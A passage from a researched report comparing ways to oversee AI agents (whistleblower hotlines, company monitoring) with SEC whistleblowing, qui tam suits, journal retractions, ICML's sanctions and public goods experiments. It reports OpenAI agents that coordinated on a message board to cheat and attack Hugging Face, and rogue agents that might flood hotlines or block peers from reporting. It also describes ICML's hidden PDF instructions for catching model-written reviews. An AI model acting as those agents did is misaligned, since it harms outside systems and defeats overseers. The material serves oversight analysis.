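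Unlike the feedback sent through DeepMind's tool, which went unread, hotline reports go to human researchers who can check a claim, contact the company that runs the agents, or publish what they have learned. The researchers cannot suspend an agent or revoke its credentials, because only the company or the owner of the affected system can do that. Even when Greenblatt and his colleagues were working inside OpenAI, they could not query the main model involved and had to ask the company for the data they wanted.

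Agents have made little recorded use of the hotlines so far. Heute, citing the technology magazine t3n, counted three reports from agents, two about an incident at Hugging Face and one about an incident that is not yet public. The hotlines opened about two months after the July attack, so if the two reports concern that attack, they came too late to stop it.

The best argument for a hotline is that it needs very few honest agents. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − (399/400)¹²⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. One report would have been enough, since the board held the evidence and OpenAI could have read it. Independence is an optimistic assumption for copies of the same model, which may all stay silent for the same reason.

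False reports add up in the same way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If 20,000 agents that had seen nothing wrong each had a 1 in 400 chance of filing a mistaken report, the readers would have about 50 false reports to work through. *Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations* adds that a malicious agent could flood a hotline to paralyse legitimate systems, and that rogue agents could learn to block their peers from reaching it.

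Readers may also struggle to tell who sent a report. On the July board, any agent could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another. The agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically. A signature shows that two messages come from the same sender, which would help a hotline track which informants are reliable, but it does not show that an informant's first report is true.

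### Levine's objection

РБК-Украина's *"Горячая линия" для искусственного интеллекта* reports an objection from Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, that training AI systems to constantly watch one another risks creating total automated surveillance. He wants developers to teach them good models of collective behaviour and cooperation instead.

The July agents were already very cooperative. They shared discoveries freely and gave up their own chances of success to help agents they had never encountered. But few showed much concern for Hugging Face or for what OpenAI had asked them to do. More cooperation of that kind would have made the attack worse, so Levine's remedy would work only if it taught agents to consider people outside their group.

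His warning is more convincing for everyday work. An agent that treats every unusual action by a colleague as suspicious will send many false reports, and its colleagues may learn to hide information that it needs. A duty to report only break-ins and stolen credentials, like the one in the agenthotline.ai text, avoids much of this problem, though companies may keep adding to the list of what agents must report.

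Companies could also monitor their agents themselves. OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe, and it plans to monitor its agents' reasoning more. Agents would not have to report one another, and the alerts would go to an organisation that can shut them down. Company monitoring does not help if the company sees the warning and does nothing, as may have happened in May, whereas an outside hotline would give agents someone else to tell.

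Those outsiders would still need access to the company's records to check a claim. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is proposing a framework that would apply only to companies that join. It would require them to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records.

Even a company that believes a report can choose the wrong response. OpenAI erased a message board on 6 July, and its agents were communicating again two days later. If a hotline had alerted the company on the night of 8 July, deleting the new board would probably have delayed the agents by only a few hours. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have needed to suspend the agents and find out why so many of them were trying to cheat.

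## Human whistleblowing: Madoff, rewards and the right to sue

A hotline for AI agents depends on someone acting on the reports, and human regulators have sometimes failed to act on very good ones. In May 2000 Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, that Bernard Madoff's returns did not look genuine. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC could demand records and ask a court to freeze his assets, but the fraud continued until he confessed in December 2008. Senator Christopher Dodd put the theft at $50 billion or more when he opened a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010).

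### What Markopolos reported and what the SEC did

The SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, investigated the failure and summarised his findings in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). He found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. One of them was Markopolos's, which reached the agency in three versions, in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. (Markopolos's own timeline, which Regulatory Compliance Watch hosts, dates the second version to October 2001.)

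According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's full report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), an official in Boston did not pursue the first version, and the New York office turned down the second a day after receiving it. The third, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and listed about 30 warning signs. For example, Madoff's returns were too steady, and he claimed to trade more options than seemed possible.

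This time the SEC opened an investigation, but it assigned relatively inexperienced staff. One of them admitted in sworn SEC testimony that they had never worked on a Ponzi scheme case. The staff focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures. Markopolos offered them a file several inches thick and said he was working out the quickest ways to test whether Madoff was a fraud. Kotz found that the staff rebuffed such offers. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes one investigator's "qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst".

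Markopolos could show that the returns were implausible, but he could not see whether the trades had taken place. The SEC could have found out by asking an independent party, and over 14 years its staff came close to doing so at least five times.

| Inquiry | Available check | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Records held by the Depository Trust Company, which tracks ownership of shares | Got the records from Madoff instead of from the company |
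| First of two examinations in 2004 and 2005 | Trade data from the brokers' self-regulatory body, the NASD | Drafted a request but never sent it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
| Second of the two examinations | Records from a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that the account showed no activity, and did not follow up |
| Investigation of Markopolos's third complaint | Madoff's options positions on a certain date | Learned from the NASD that there were none, and took no further steps |
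| The same investigation | Documents from Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

Madoff expected the SEC to make such a check. Insurance Journal reports that he thought it was "game over" after he testified in May 2006 about how he cleared his trades.

Kotz found no evidence that bribery, personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the inquiries. According to The Washington Times (2009), he told senators that many people did not believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. SEC staff caught Madoff in lies and then accepted his explanations. Senator Richard Shelby said at the hearing that the SEC had shown Madoff more deference than it showed the people who had spotted his fraud. Two SEC offices also examined Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until he told one of them about the other.

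These inquiries also helped Madoff recruit investors. When potential clients hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his business, and the lack of any finding reassured them. A careless investigation can therefore do more damage than an unread complaint, because it appears to clear the offender.

Some private firms studied the same warning signs and refused to invest. An anonymous informant who wrote to the SEC in 2005 had already withdrawn more than $5 million. They could act immediately because they controlled their own money. But avoiding the fund protected only them, much as prover-beta's boycott in the DeepMind experiment did not help the agents still working on problems.

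Kotz proposed that SEC staff record why they acted on a tip or dropped it, and who made the decision. Someone experienced in the subject would have to review a tip before it was rejected, and deadlines would apply. Whenever a complaint made specific allegations of fraud, examiners would check a sample of trades with an outside party. These rules would probably have exposed Madoff, but they would still leave the decision with the agency, and a witness whose tip was wrongly rejected could not challenge the rejection.

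### Paying the witness

In 2010, Congress created an SEC programme that offers whistleblowers money and legal protection. The SEC pays a whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects if the person voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). If the SEC orders a penalty of $20 million but collects only $5 million, the award is between $500,000 and $1.5 million. One whistleblower in 2025 saved SEC staff a lot of work but received nothing because the agency had not yet collected any money.

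The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in the fiscal year ending September 2025. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, including one award of about $98 million shared by two people, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. In the first quarter of the next fiscal year, October to December 2025, the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The same outlet reports that the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people that fiscal year by 10 August 2026.

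A whistleblower whose employer retaliates can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this remedy covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who has told only a manager doesn't qualify.

The programme gives people a reason to come forward with good evidence, but Markopolos was already willing to report repeatedly and in detail. The 2010 rules would not have given him the power he most needed, because he would still have depended on an SEC employee to send a letter to the NASD. He would also have earned nothing while the agency failed to act.

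### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act of 1863 gives witnesses more power by letting a private person sue someone who has defrauded the US government, a procedure called *qui tam*.

1. The whistleblower, whom the law calls a relator, files a complaint in a federal court and gives the government the supporting evidence. The complaint stays secret at first, even from the accused.
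2. The Justice Department investigates. It has 60 days but can ask the court for more time, and many investigations take years.
3. The department decides whether to take over the case. It can also ask the court to dismiss it.
4. If the department declines to take over, the relator can continue alone and use the court's power to demand documents and testimony.
5. If the case succeeds, the defendant normally pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered, with the higher shares going to those who continued alone.

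The fourth step removes the official's power to end a case by doing nothing. A relator can get a judge to hear the evidence and can obtain records that an outsider would never see. Markopolos could do neither, and he could not have used the False Claims Act against Madoff because the victims were mostly private investors. By 2009 he was working with lawyers on cases under the Act.

Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, the highest annual total so far, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits that year, and the government opened 401 investigations of its own. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) reports that whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the total.

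In fiscal year 2025, 43 percent of the money from whistleblower suits, about $2.3 billion, came from cases the government had not joined, according to *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025*, by the law firm Whistleblower Law Collaborative. But The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the annual total includes judgments under appeal. One of these is a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen, which relators won without the government and from which the government has not yet collected anything. Excluding that judgment, the share from cases the government did not join falls to about 17 percent. The right to continue alone still matters, but most of the $2.3 billion comes from one unpaid judgment.

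Defendants argue that the Constitution does not allow private citizens to enforce public law in this way. A federal judge in Florida agreed in *Zafirov* in 2024, treating relators as government officers, whom the Constitution requires the executive branch to appoint. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports. It held that relators are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing" position, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

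The case now returns to the Florida judge, who still has to decide whether these suits take executive power from the president and whether they prevent the president from ensuring that officials execute the law faithfully. Three Supreme Court justices have invited challenges to the law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions*, and the court needs four votes to take a case. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, heard arguments in the appeal of the Janssen judgment in March 2026.

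For now, relators can still sue. The dispute is about who controls a private enforcer, and the main argument that the government remains in charge is that it can take over a case or seek its dismissal.

### Stopping first and deciding later

A False Claims Act case can take years, and the fraud may continue in the meantime. Stop-work authority instead lets a worker halt an operation first and have it investigated afterwards.

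On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord. The worker doesn't need permission or proof. A team leader comes over, and if the two cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. Workers pull the cord many times in a shift, and most pulls don't stop the line because the team leader solves the problem in time.

Workers sometimes have the authority to stop work and do not use it. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had this authority in April 2010. They saw abnormal pressure readings but carried on, and the well blew out, killing 11 people. A joint federal investigation listed the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause. US regulators later required offshore operators to give everyone on site the authority to stop work.

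There appears to be no industry-wide count of how often workers stop a job. A count would be hard to interpret, since a site with no stoppages might be very safe or might employ people who are afraid to speak up. Workers probably pull the Toyota cord often because doing so is routine and brings help within moments, whereas halting a drilling rig is expensive and draws attention to whoever did it.

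Someone with a similar power over Madoff's fund could have blocked new deposits while the SEC checked his trades. That check was simple, so the hold might have lasted only a few days. But news of a hold can make investors in an honest fund rush to withdraw their money, so even a reversible order can do permanent damage. Stop-work authority suits settings where a pause does little harm and someone can check the claim quickly.

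### Who exposes fraud and what it costs them

Outsiders like Markopolos, who was neither a regulator nor one of Madoff's employees, expose a good deal of fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) identified who brought to light each reported fraud in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The final sample contained 216 cases at companies with more than $750 million in assets.

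Investors, auditors and the SEC exposed fewer frauds than their roles would suggest. In a 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues, employees accounted for 19 percent of cases, industry regulators for 16 percent and the media for 14 percent. People and bodies with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 percent before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, and just over half afterwards.

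Employees often suffered for coming forward. In 82 percent of the cases where the published study could name the employee, that person claimed to have been fired, to have quit under duress or to have had their responsibilities significantly changed. These are the employees' own accounts, and some may have had other disputes with their employers. Still, Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The study found good incentives for two groups, journalists on large cases and employees who could bring a *qui tam* suit.

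Health care offers a test of the second group, because the government pays many of the industry's bills and employees can therefore often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. But health care companies also differ from others in many other ways. The comparison also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of power, because an employee who sues gets both a share of the recovery and the right to continue the case without the government.

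A study of reported frauds also misses the cases in which every witness stayed silent. The same three economists later estimated how much fraud goes undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the audit firm collapsed. They concluded that only about a third of fraud comes to light in normal times. Fear of retaliation may therefore suppress more reports than the 2010 study could show.

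### Opportunism, retaliation and overload

Rewards may attract people with weak or invented claims, but the 2007 draft found that financial incentives helped expose frauds against the government "without increasing frivolous suits". This is partly because neither programme pays for unsuccessful accusations. A court can also order a relator who brings a clearly frivolous suit to pay the defendant's legal fees. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025.

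Rewards may also lead a witness to delay reporting. Relators receive a share of three times the government's loss, so they gain if the fraud grows before they report it. The law counters this by allowing only the first relator to sue over a given fraud. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in 2025. It does not require whistleblowers to be innocent, but it also reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

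Retaliation is harder to address. A new *qui tam* complaint is kept secret at first, which gives relators some time, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. But colleagues can often guess who knew about a fraud, and an award that arrives several years later doesn't help a fired employee pay rent in the meantime. The SEC acknowledges that some whistleblowers who shared an award of about $12 million in 2025 had suffered hardships because they reported.

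Overload has become a practical problem at the SEC. The agency received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 24,980 tips it received in 2024. Tips from everyone else therefore rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000. The agency's headcount fell by 17 percent in 2025, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026).

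An agency can deal with most of the load from those two people by reviewing each sender's messages together, but it can't do that with 15,000 tips from different senders. The False Claims Act relieves some of the pressure by letting relators and their lawyers continue cases that officials have no time for, though this moves some of the work to the courts. But overload does not explain the Madoff failure. SEC staff read the third complaint, opened an investigation and took Madoff's testimony. They had time to write a letter to his European trading partners but did not send it.

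### Money, careers and fear in software agents

Rewards work on people partly because a witness who risks losing a salary may need a large award to come forward. An AI agent has no salary to lose and nothing to spend an award on, so copying the SEC's payments would achieve little by itself. Designers could train agents to pursue credits for successful reports, but that might also teach them to let a violation grow until reporting it earned more credits, as a relator might delay suing to get a larger award.

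Laws against dismissal would also do little for an agent, though it could face other kinds of retaliation. Peers could refuse to work with an agent that reports them, and a company could retrain its models to report less. Both would reduce the number of future reports, even if the agent feared neither.

Designers may overlook that human motives also limit false reports. Markopolos had to work hard to document 30 warning signs, and a relator usually has to persuade a lawyer to take the case. An agent can write an equally detailed accusation in seconds and send it to every available channel. If two people can produce 12,000 tips in a year, a few faulty agents could produce that many in an afternoon. The SEC's lifetime bar would not stop them if they could return under new names.

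Some of the procedural remedies depend much less on what the witness wants. An agent system could log the reason for rejecting each report, require a check against records that the accused agent does not control, and allow a report to go to a second reviewer if the first does not act by a deadline. But the right to continue alone, as in a False Claims Act case, requires a witness willing to pursue the case for years. Whistleblowers do so partly for a share of the money recovered. An agent would need an instruction to continue and a budget for the work, and it might still stop when its current task ended.

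Stop-work authority raises a similar difficulty. A worker may hesitate to halt a job because colleagues will resent the delay or a manager will ask about the cost. An agent may have neither worry but still carry on because its training rewards finishing the task. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up even on impossible tasks, so job protection might not get agents like them to use a stop button.

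## Scientific peer review before and after publication

Scientific journals expect their editors to reject papers routinely, and before publication an editor can do so with a short email. After publication, a reader who can show that a paper's data are false can only ask the journal to act, and may wait years for an answer. Researchers write, referee and read the papers, so much the same community has strong power to stop a paper before publication and weak power afterwards.

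### The power to reject

An editor who thinks a manuscript is worth considering sends it to referees, usually two or three researchers in the same field, who comment on it and recommend whether to publish. The referees only advise the editor, who makes the decision and can also reject a paper without consulting anyone (a desk rejection).

An editor can reject a paper over an unresolved doubt, because authors have to persuade the journal that their work is sound. Rejected authors can appeal to the editor or simply submit the paper to another journal. In Retraction Watch's interview *10 years ago, Elisabeth Bik published a preprint heard around the world* (2026), the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik recalls that her best-known study was rejected four or five times before it was published.

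A mistaken rejection therefore tends to delay a paper by months rather than prevent its publication, which makes the low standard of proof easier to defend. But bad papers can also be resubmitted elsewhere, so a veto protects only one journal. Keeping a bad paper out of the rest of the literature depends on other editors rejecting it too.

### What readers can do

A reader who finds a problem in a published paper can write to the editor, submit a formal comment, or post on PubPeer, a website where anyone can discuss papers, anonymously if they like. None of these changes the paper. The journal can correct it, attach an expression of concern (a notice that the work may be unreliable), or retract it, which leaves the paper online with a notice telling readers not to rely on it. In rare cases, the publisher removes the paper from its site. A journal can also do nothing and remain silent, as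 *Maintaining the integrity of the biomedical research record* points out.

Publication also reverses the burden of proof. Most large publishers follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). In its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), COPE told editors to consider retraction when they had "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable", or on other grounds such as plagiarism. A doubt that would have led a journal to reject the manuscript is no longer enough to retract the paper. In its 2025 revision, COPE moved part of the burden back to authors by telling journals to retract work whose authorship they cannot verify (Library Learning Space, 2025).

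### What happened to 782 papers

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, looked for duplicated images that editors and referees had missed. Bik searched 20,621 papers, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, for photographs that appeared twice under different descriptions, spending about a minute on each paper. Most were images of western blots, a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands. Her two co-authors then independently checked every suspicious image, and a paper counted only if all three agreed.

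The study found duplicated images in 782 papers, or 3.8 percent of those examined. About 29 percent of these papers contained simple repeats, which are the most likely to be honest mistakes. Another 46 percent contained duplicates that had been shifted, rotated or flipped, and 25 percent contained duplicates that had been altered, for example by copying a band from one part of a blot to another. The study could not establish anyone's intentions, but moving or altering an image takes deliberate effort.

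Bik reported all 782 papers to the journals, most of them in 2015. Science Chronicle (2019) and Retraction Watch published her counts of the outcomes.

| Outcome | By 2019 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 44 | 177 |
| Expression of concern | 2 | 42 |
| Corrected | 196 | 256 |
| No known action | 540 | 307 |

After about ten years, 39 percent of the papers Bik had reported still carried no notice of any kind. One that she reported in 2015 was not retracted until 2024. Her evidence was good, and any editor could check it by comparing two pictures side by side, so doubts about her accuracy can't explain much of the delay.

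Because of her work, critics also tag her family on social media and write to the hosts of her talks to call her a fraud.

### Three years for a decision

More recent complaints have not done much better. Between 2017 and 2024, Shivantha, Au and colleagues wrote to journals about 891 papers, mostly on women's health, that they considered untrustworthy. Their 2025 paper, *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, reports that the journals had reached a decision on 263 by April 2024. The estimated median wait for a decision was 38 months, and only 13 percent of complaints produced one within a year.

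The total is low partly because some complaints were still new. But 96 of the 187 papers the team reported in 2021 still had no decision more than two years later.

Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, examined 608 papers on a type of brain haemorrhage and judged 243 problematic. They posted the problems on PubPeer and sent them to the journals, starting in August 2023. By July 2025, 86 of the 243 papers had a correction, a retraction or some kind of warning. Nine of the 55 corrections left a problem unresolved or contained a new one.

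*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found that the median time from publication to retraction ranged from 41 days at the engineering society IEEE to 1,568 days, or 4.3 years, at PLoS. These figures include the time before anyone noticed a problem, so they don't measure how long a journal took to respond to a complaint. About 94 percent of IEEE's retractions have notices with limited or no information, which leaves readers unsure what was wrong and gives authors little to contest.

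### Why journals act slowly

Investigations take less staff time than the delays suggest. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* reports an average of six hours per published paper at one biology journal. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) report in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* that the figure can reach 10 hours at the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes 15 journals. Even with 10 hours of work, most of a 38-month delay must be spent waiting for replies or for someone to pick up the case.

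Journals often wait for the author's employer to investigate concerns about a paper. COPE's guidelines recommend that the employer investigate, although it has its own reputation to protect. Retraction Watch's *Anatomy of a retraction* (2025) follows two papers that drew PubPeer comments by April 2018. The University of Dundee investigated, then a funder did, and then the journals struggled with conflicting accounts. The journals retracted the papers in July and October 2024, and other researchers had kept citing them in the meantime.

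Even an institution's verdict does not always make journals act faster. Retraction Watch's *A university's three-year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024) describes a Maryland university that, after finishing its own investigation, wrote to seven journals in 2021 about 11 papers with fabricated or duplicated data. Three years later, the journals had corrected three of the papers and retracted two, and there was no sign of action on the other six.

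Legal threats add to the delay. *17 months* (Bolnick, 2021) describes how *The American Naturalist*, the journal Bolnick edited, reached clear conclusions about one ecologist's work within a few months. After legal threats, the journal opened a second, more extensive investigation in private, which mostly confirmed the first. The whole process took 17 months, even though the editors wanted to act.

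Other publishers may not want to correct papers because they fear that admitting errors will hurt their reputation and income, according to Scientific American's *Science Corrects Itself, Right?*. COPE's guidelines set no deadlines, so nothing forces publishers to act quickly. In 2023, a committee of the British parliament recommended that publishers respond within two months, but Shivantha and colleagues found that publishers don't follow this recommendation.

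The same team's results suggest that much of the delay is within a journal's control. *The European Journal of Contraception and Reproductive Health Care* resolved 19 of the 24 complaints it received and retracted 18 papers. The journal *Contraception*, which covers a similar subject and received complaints from the same people, resolved none of its 11.

### The journals' case for caution

Editors have good reasons not to retract a paper as soon as someone complains. A retraction can damage a career, and iSchools' *Retraction Delay* argues that scholars should therefore expect a systematic review first, although most journals lack a formal system for one. The reviewers may need confidential data that the original referees never saw. *Why retractions are so slow* (2017) explains that even an investigation can harm an innocent author, so investigating committees usually refuse to confirm that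 one is under way.

Honest error is also common. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* found duplicated images in 59 of 960 papers from one journal. The editors corrected 41, retracted five and took no action on 13. Confirming that a paper contained duplicated images did not settle what penalty was appropriate. A rule that retracted every such paper would have withdrawn 54 that the editors did not think deserved it.

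Careful complainants are usually right that something is wrong. Of the 263 decisions that Shivantha and colleagues received, 227 were retractions or expressions of concern. Aquarius and colleagues cleared only seven of the 250 papers they first suspected. Both teams spent years on this work, and complaints from the general public would probably be less reliable. The journals may also have decided the clearest cases first.

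The danger of a wrongful retraction is a reason to investigate before retracting, but a much weaker reason to leave readers without a warning for three years. An expression of concern is the closest thing journals have to a quarantine, and they can withdraw it if the authors turn out to be right. Publishers differ greatly in how much they use it. In Oppenlaender's data, expressions of concern make up 27 percent of the recorded actions at SAGE and almost none at IEEE.

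Authors who suffer a wrongful retraction seldom get it reversed. The ten publishers reinstated 98 papers, about one for every 470 retractions, and 86 of those were at Elsevier. Seven publishers have no reinstatements on record, and it seems more likely that they rarely reopen a case than that they have never made a mistake.

### Paper mills, delisting and bans

Slow case-by-case investigation works especially badly against paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fake or worthless papers and sell places on the author list. In the blog post *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, Reese Richardson (2025) summarises a study he led of organised fraud. He reports that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while retractions double every three to four. If both trends held for six years, suspected paper-mill products would grow sixteenfold and retractions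 at most fourfold.

Richardson estimates that journals will retract only about one in four paper-mill products. In the deterrence condition from the start of this report, that makes p × q about 0.25, so a penalty would have to exceed four times the gain to deter a buyer. Losing the paper is a much smaller penalty than that, because the author may already have the degree or promotion it was meant to secure.

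Some editors who could reject problematic papers instead help them get published. At the journal *PLOS One*, Richardson and his co-authors identified a network of editors who handled one another's submissions and accepted problematic papers far more often than chance would explain. Outsiders would need the power to check or remove such editors, because giving editors themselves stronger powers would not help.

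Databases such as Web of Science and Scopus can sanction a whole journal by delisting it, which means they stop indexing its papers. Many universities count only indexed papers when they hire or promote, so a delisted journal loses much of its value to authors. But Richardson found that the databases delist fewer than 100 journals a year, while Web of Science alone covers more than 22,000. A broker in India that guaranteed publication in a list of journals quickly replaced any that were delisted. Delisting also penalises honest authors who published in the journal.

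Publishers can ban authors from submitting, but a ban normally covers only the publisher's own journals. Oppenlaender counted 5,661 authors with retractions at two or more publishers. Among them, Joachim Boldt has the most retractions, with 129 across three publishers. A publisher can't enforce another's ban if it doesn't know about it, and it may choose not to even if it does.

### How a conference punished 398 reviewers

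In the clearest recent example of quick enforcement, the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers in March 2026, about 2 percent of all submissions, because a reviewer linked to each paper had used a language model after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers did this.

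ICML requires every submission to nominate a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in return. In 2026 reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

They then hid text in every submission's PDF, invisible to human readers, instructing any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a Policy A review, a person checked that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text.

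The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 percent of all reviews. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool for breaking the rule in more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and they lost the submissions on behalf of which they had been reviewing. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false match by coincidence at 0.0001.

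The method caught mostly careless offenders, who gave the PDF to a model and pasted in its answer. It was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so others could avoid it. In terms of deterrence, p was low, but q was very high by the standards of this section, since 79 percent of the people caught lost at least one paper.

ICML could act quickly, without a university investigation, because the reviewers had accepted an explicit rule and the evidence needed little interpretation. The organisers could also still withhold something the offenders wanted, whereas a journal that retracts a paper years later is trying to take back a benefit the author has already enjoyed.

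The penalty was blunt, however, and co-authors lost papers because of reviews they hadn't written. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions, so a thoughtful review drafted with a model's help counted the same as a worthless one. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, had to look for replacements, and the organisers expected some of the punished reviewers to stop responding. Agarwal and colleagues describe human checks before the penalty but no appeal after it. The lack of an appeal would be a serious defect if the sanction were permanent, but the authors could submit the same paper to another conference.

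Other conferences are also using their power to reject papers. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, announced that it would desk-reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it.

### Checking before or after

A check before publication makes every honest author wait so that the journal can stop a few bad papers. ASM's figures give an idea of the price. From March 2023 it ran image-checking software on 2,627 accepted manuscripts over a year and had a specialist verify the results. It found concerns in 410, including duplicated images in 248. Authors could resolve most of these by replacing a figure or explaining it, and ASM withdrew its acceptance of only six papers. (Chaturvedi and colleagues give the duplication rate as 3.9 percent, close to Bik's 3.8, but they divide by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts. Among those that went through the software it was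 9.4 percent.)

Resolving a concern took an average of 1.5 hours before publication, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. If 40 of every 1,000 papers have a problem, resolving them takes 60 hours before publication and up to 400 afterwards. The difference of up to 340 hours is about 20 minutes for each of the 1,000 papers, so screening every paper could save staff time if it takes less than that per paper, and Bik needed about a minute.

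This calculation assumes that a journal handles every complaint it receives. A journal that ignores most complaints avoids most of the 400 hours but leaves its readers with the flawed papers. That may be one reason many journals did not adopt such a quick check sooner. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which began screening images early, had duplications in only 0.3 percent of its papers in Bik and colleagues' sample, compared with 12.4 percent at the worst journal. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the number of images per paper, or dishonest authors choosing to submit elsewhere.

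The harm from checking a paper late grows as other people use it. A presentation at the National Academies cites 172 clinical trials by one research group that appear in 888 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies to guide doctors. Five years after critics raised concerns, most of the problematic trials had still not been retracted. Even after a trial is retracted, someone has to find each review that used it, redo the analysis and tell the doctors who relied on the review. Shivantha and colleagues describe an audit of 18 reviews in which removing untrustworthy trials made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six.

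Checking every paper thoroughly before publication is not realistic either. Software can compare images in minutes, but finding out whether a clinical trial took place may require patient records and months of work. Journals would publish very little if they did that for every submission. It makes more sense to run the quick checks on every paper and reserve the slower ones for papers that attract a credible complaint or that many others depend on. Someone must still act on the complaint before the errors spread. Even IEEE's 41 days would be far too slow for a shared library like the one in the DeepMind experiment, where agents copied fake proofs within minutes.

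## Punishment and expulsion in public goods experiments

Journals, regulators and AI companies leave the decision to act to an official, who may take years to decide or never decide at all. Since the early 1990s, economists have run experiments that instead let group members penalise one another directly. Players can usually see who is cheating, so the results mostly reflect what the power to respond adds. Researchers have since given similar powers to language models, with quite different results.

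### How the game works

In a public goods game, each player decides how many of their tokens to put into a common pot. The pot grows, and the players share it equally, regardless of how much each put in. In a common version, four players start each round with 20 tokens, and every token in the pot returns 0.4 of a token to each player. A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

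| Choices | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute everything | 80 × 0.4 = 32 | n/a |
| Three contribute everything, one keeps everything | 60 × 0.4 = 24 | 20 + 24 = 44 |
| Nobody contributes | n/a | 20 |

A player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them, whatever the other three do. If all four keep their tokens, each earns 20 instead of the 32 they would earn if everyone contributed everything.

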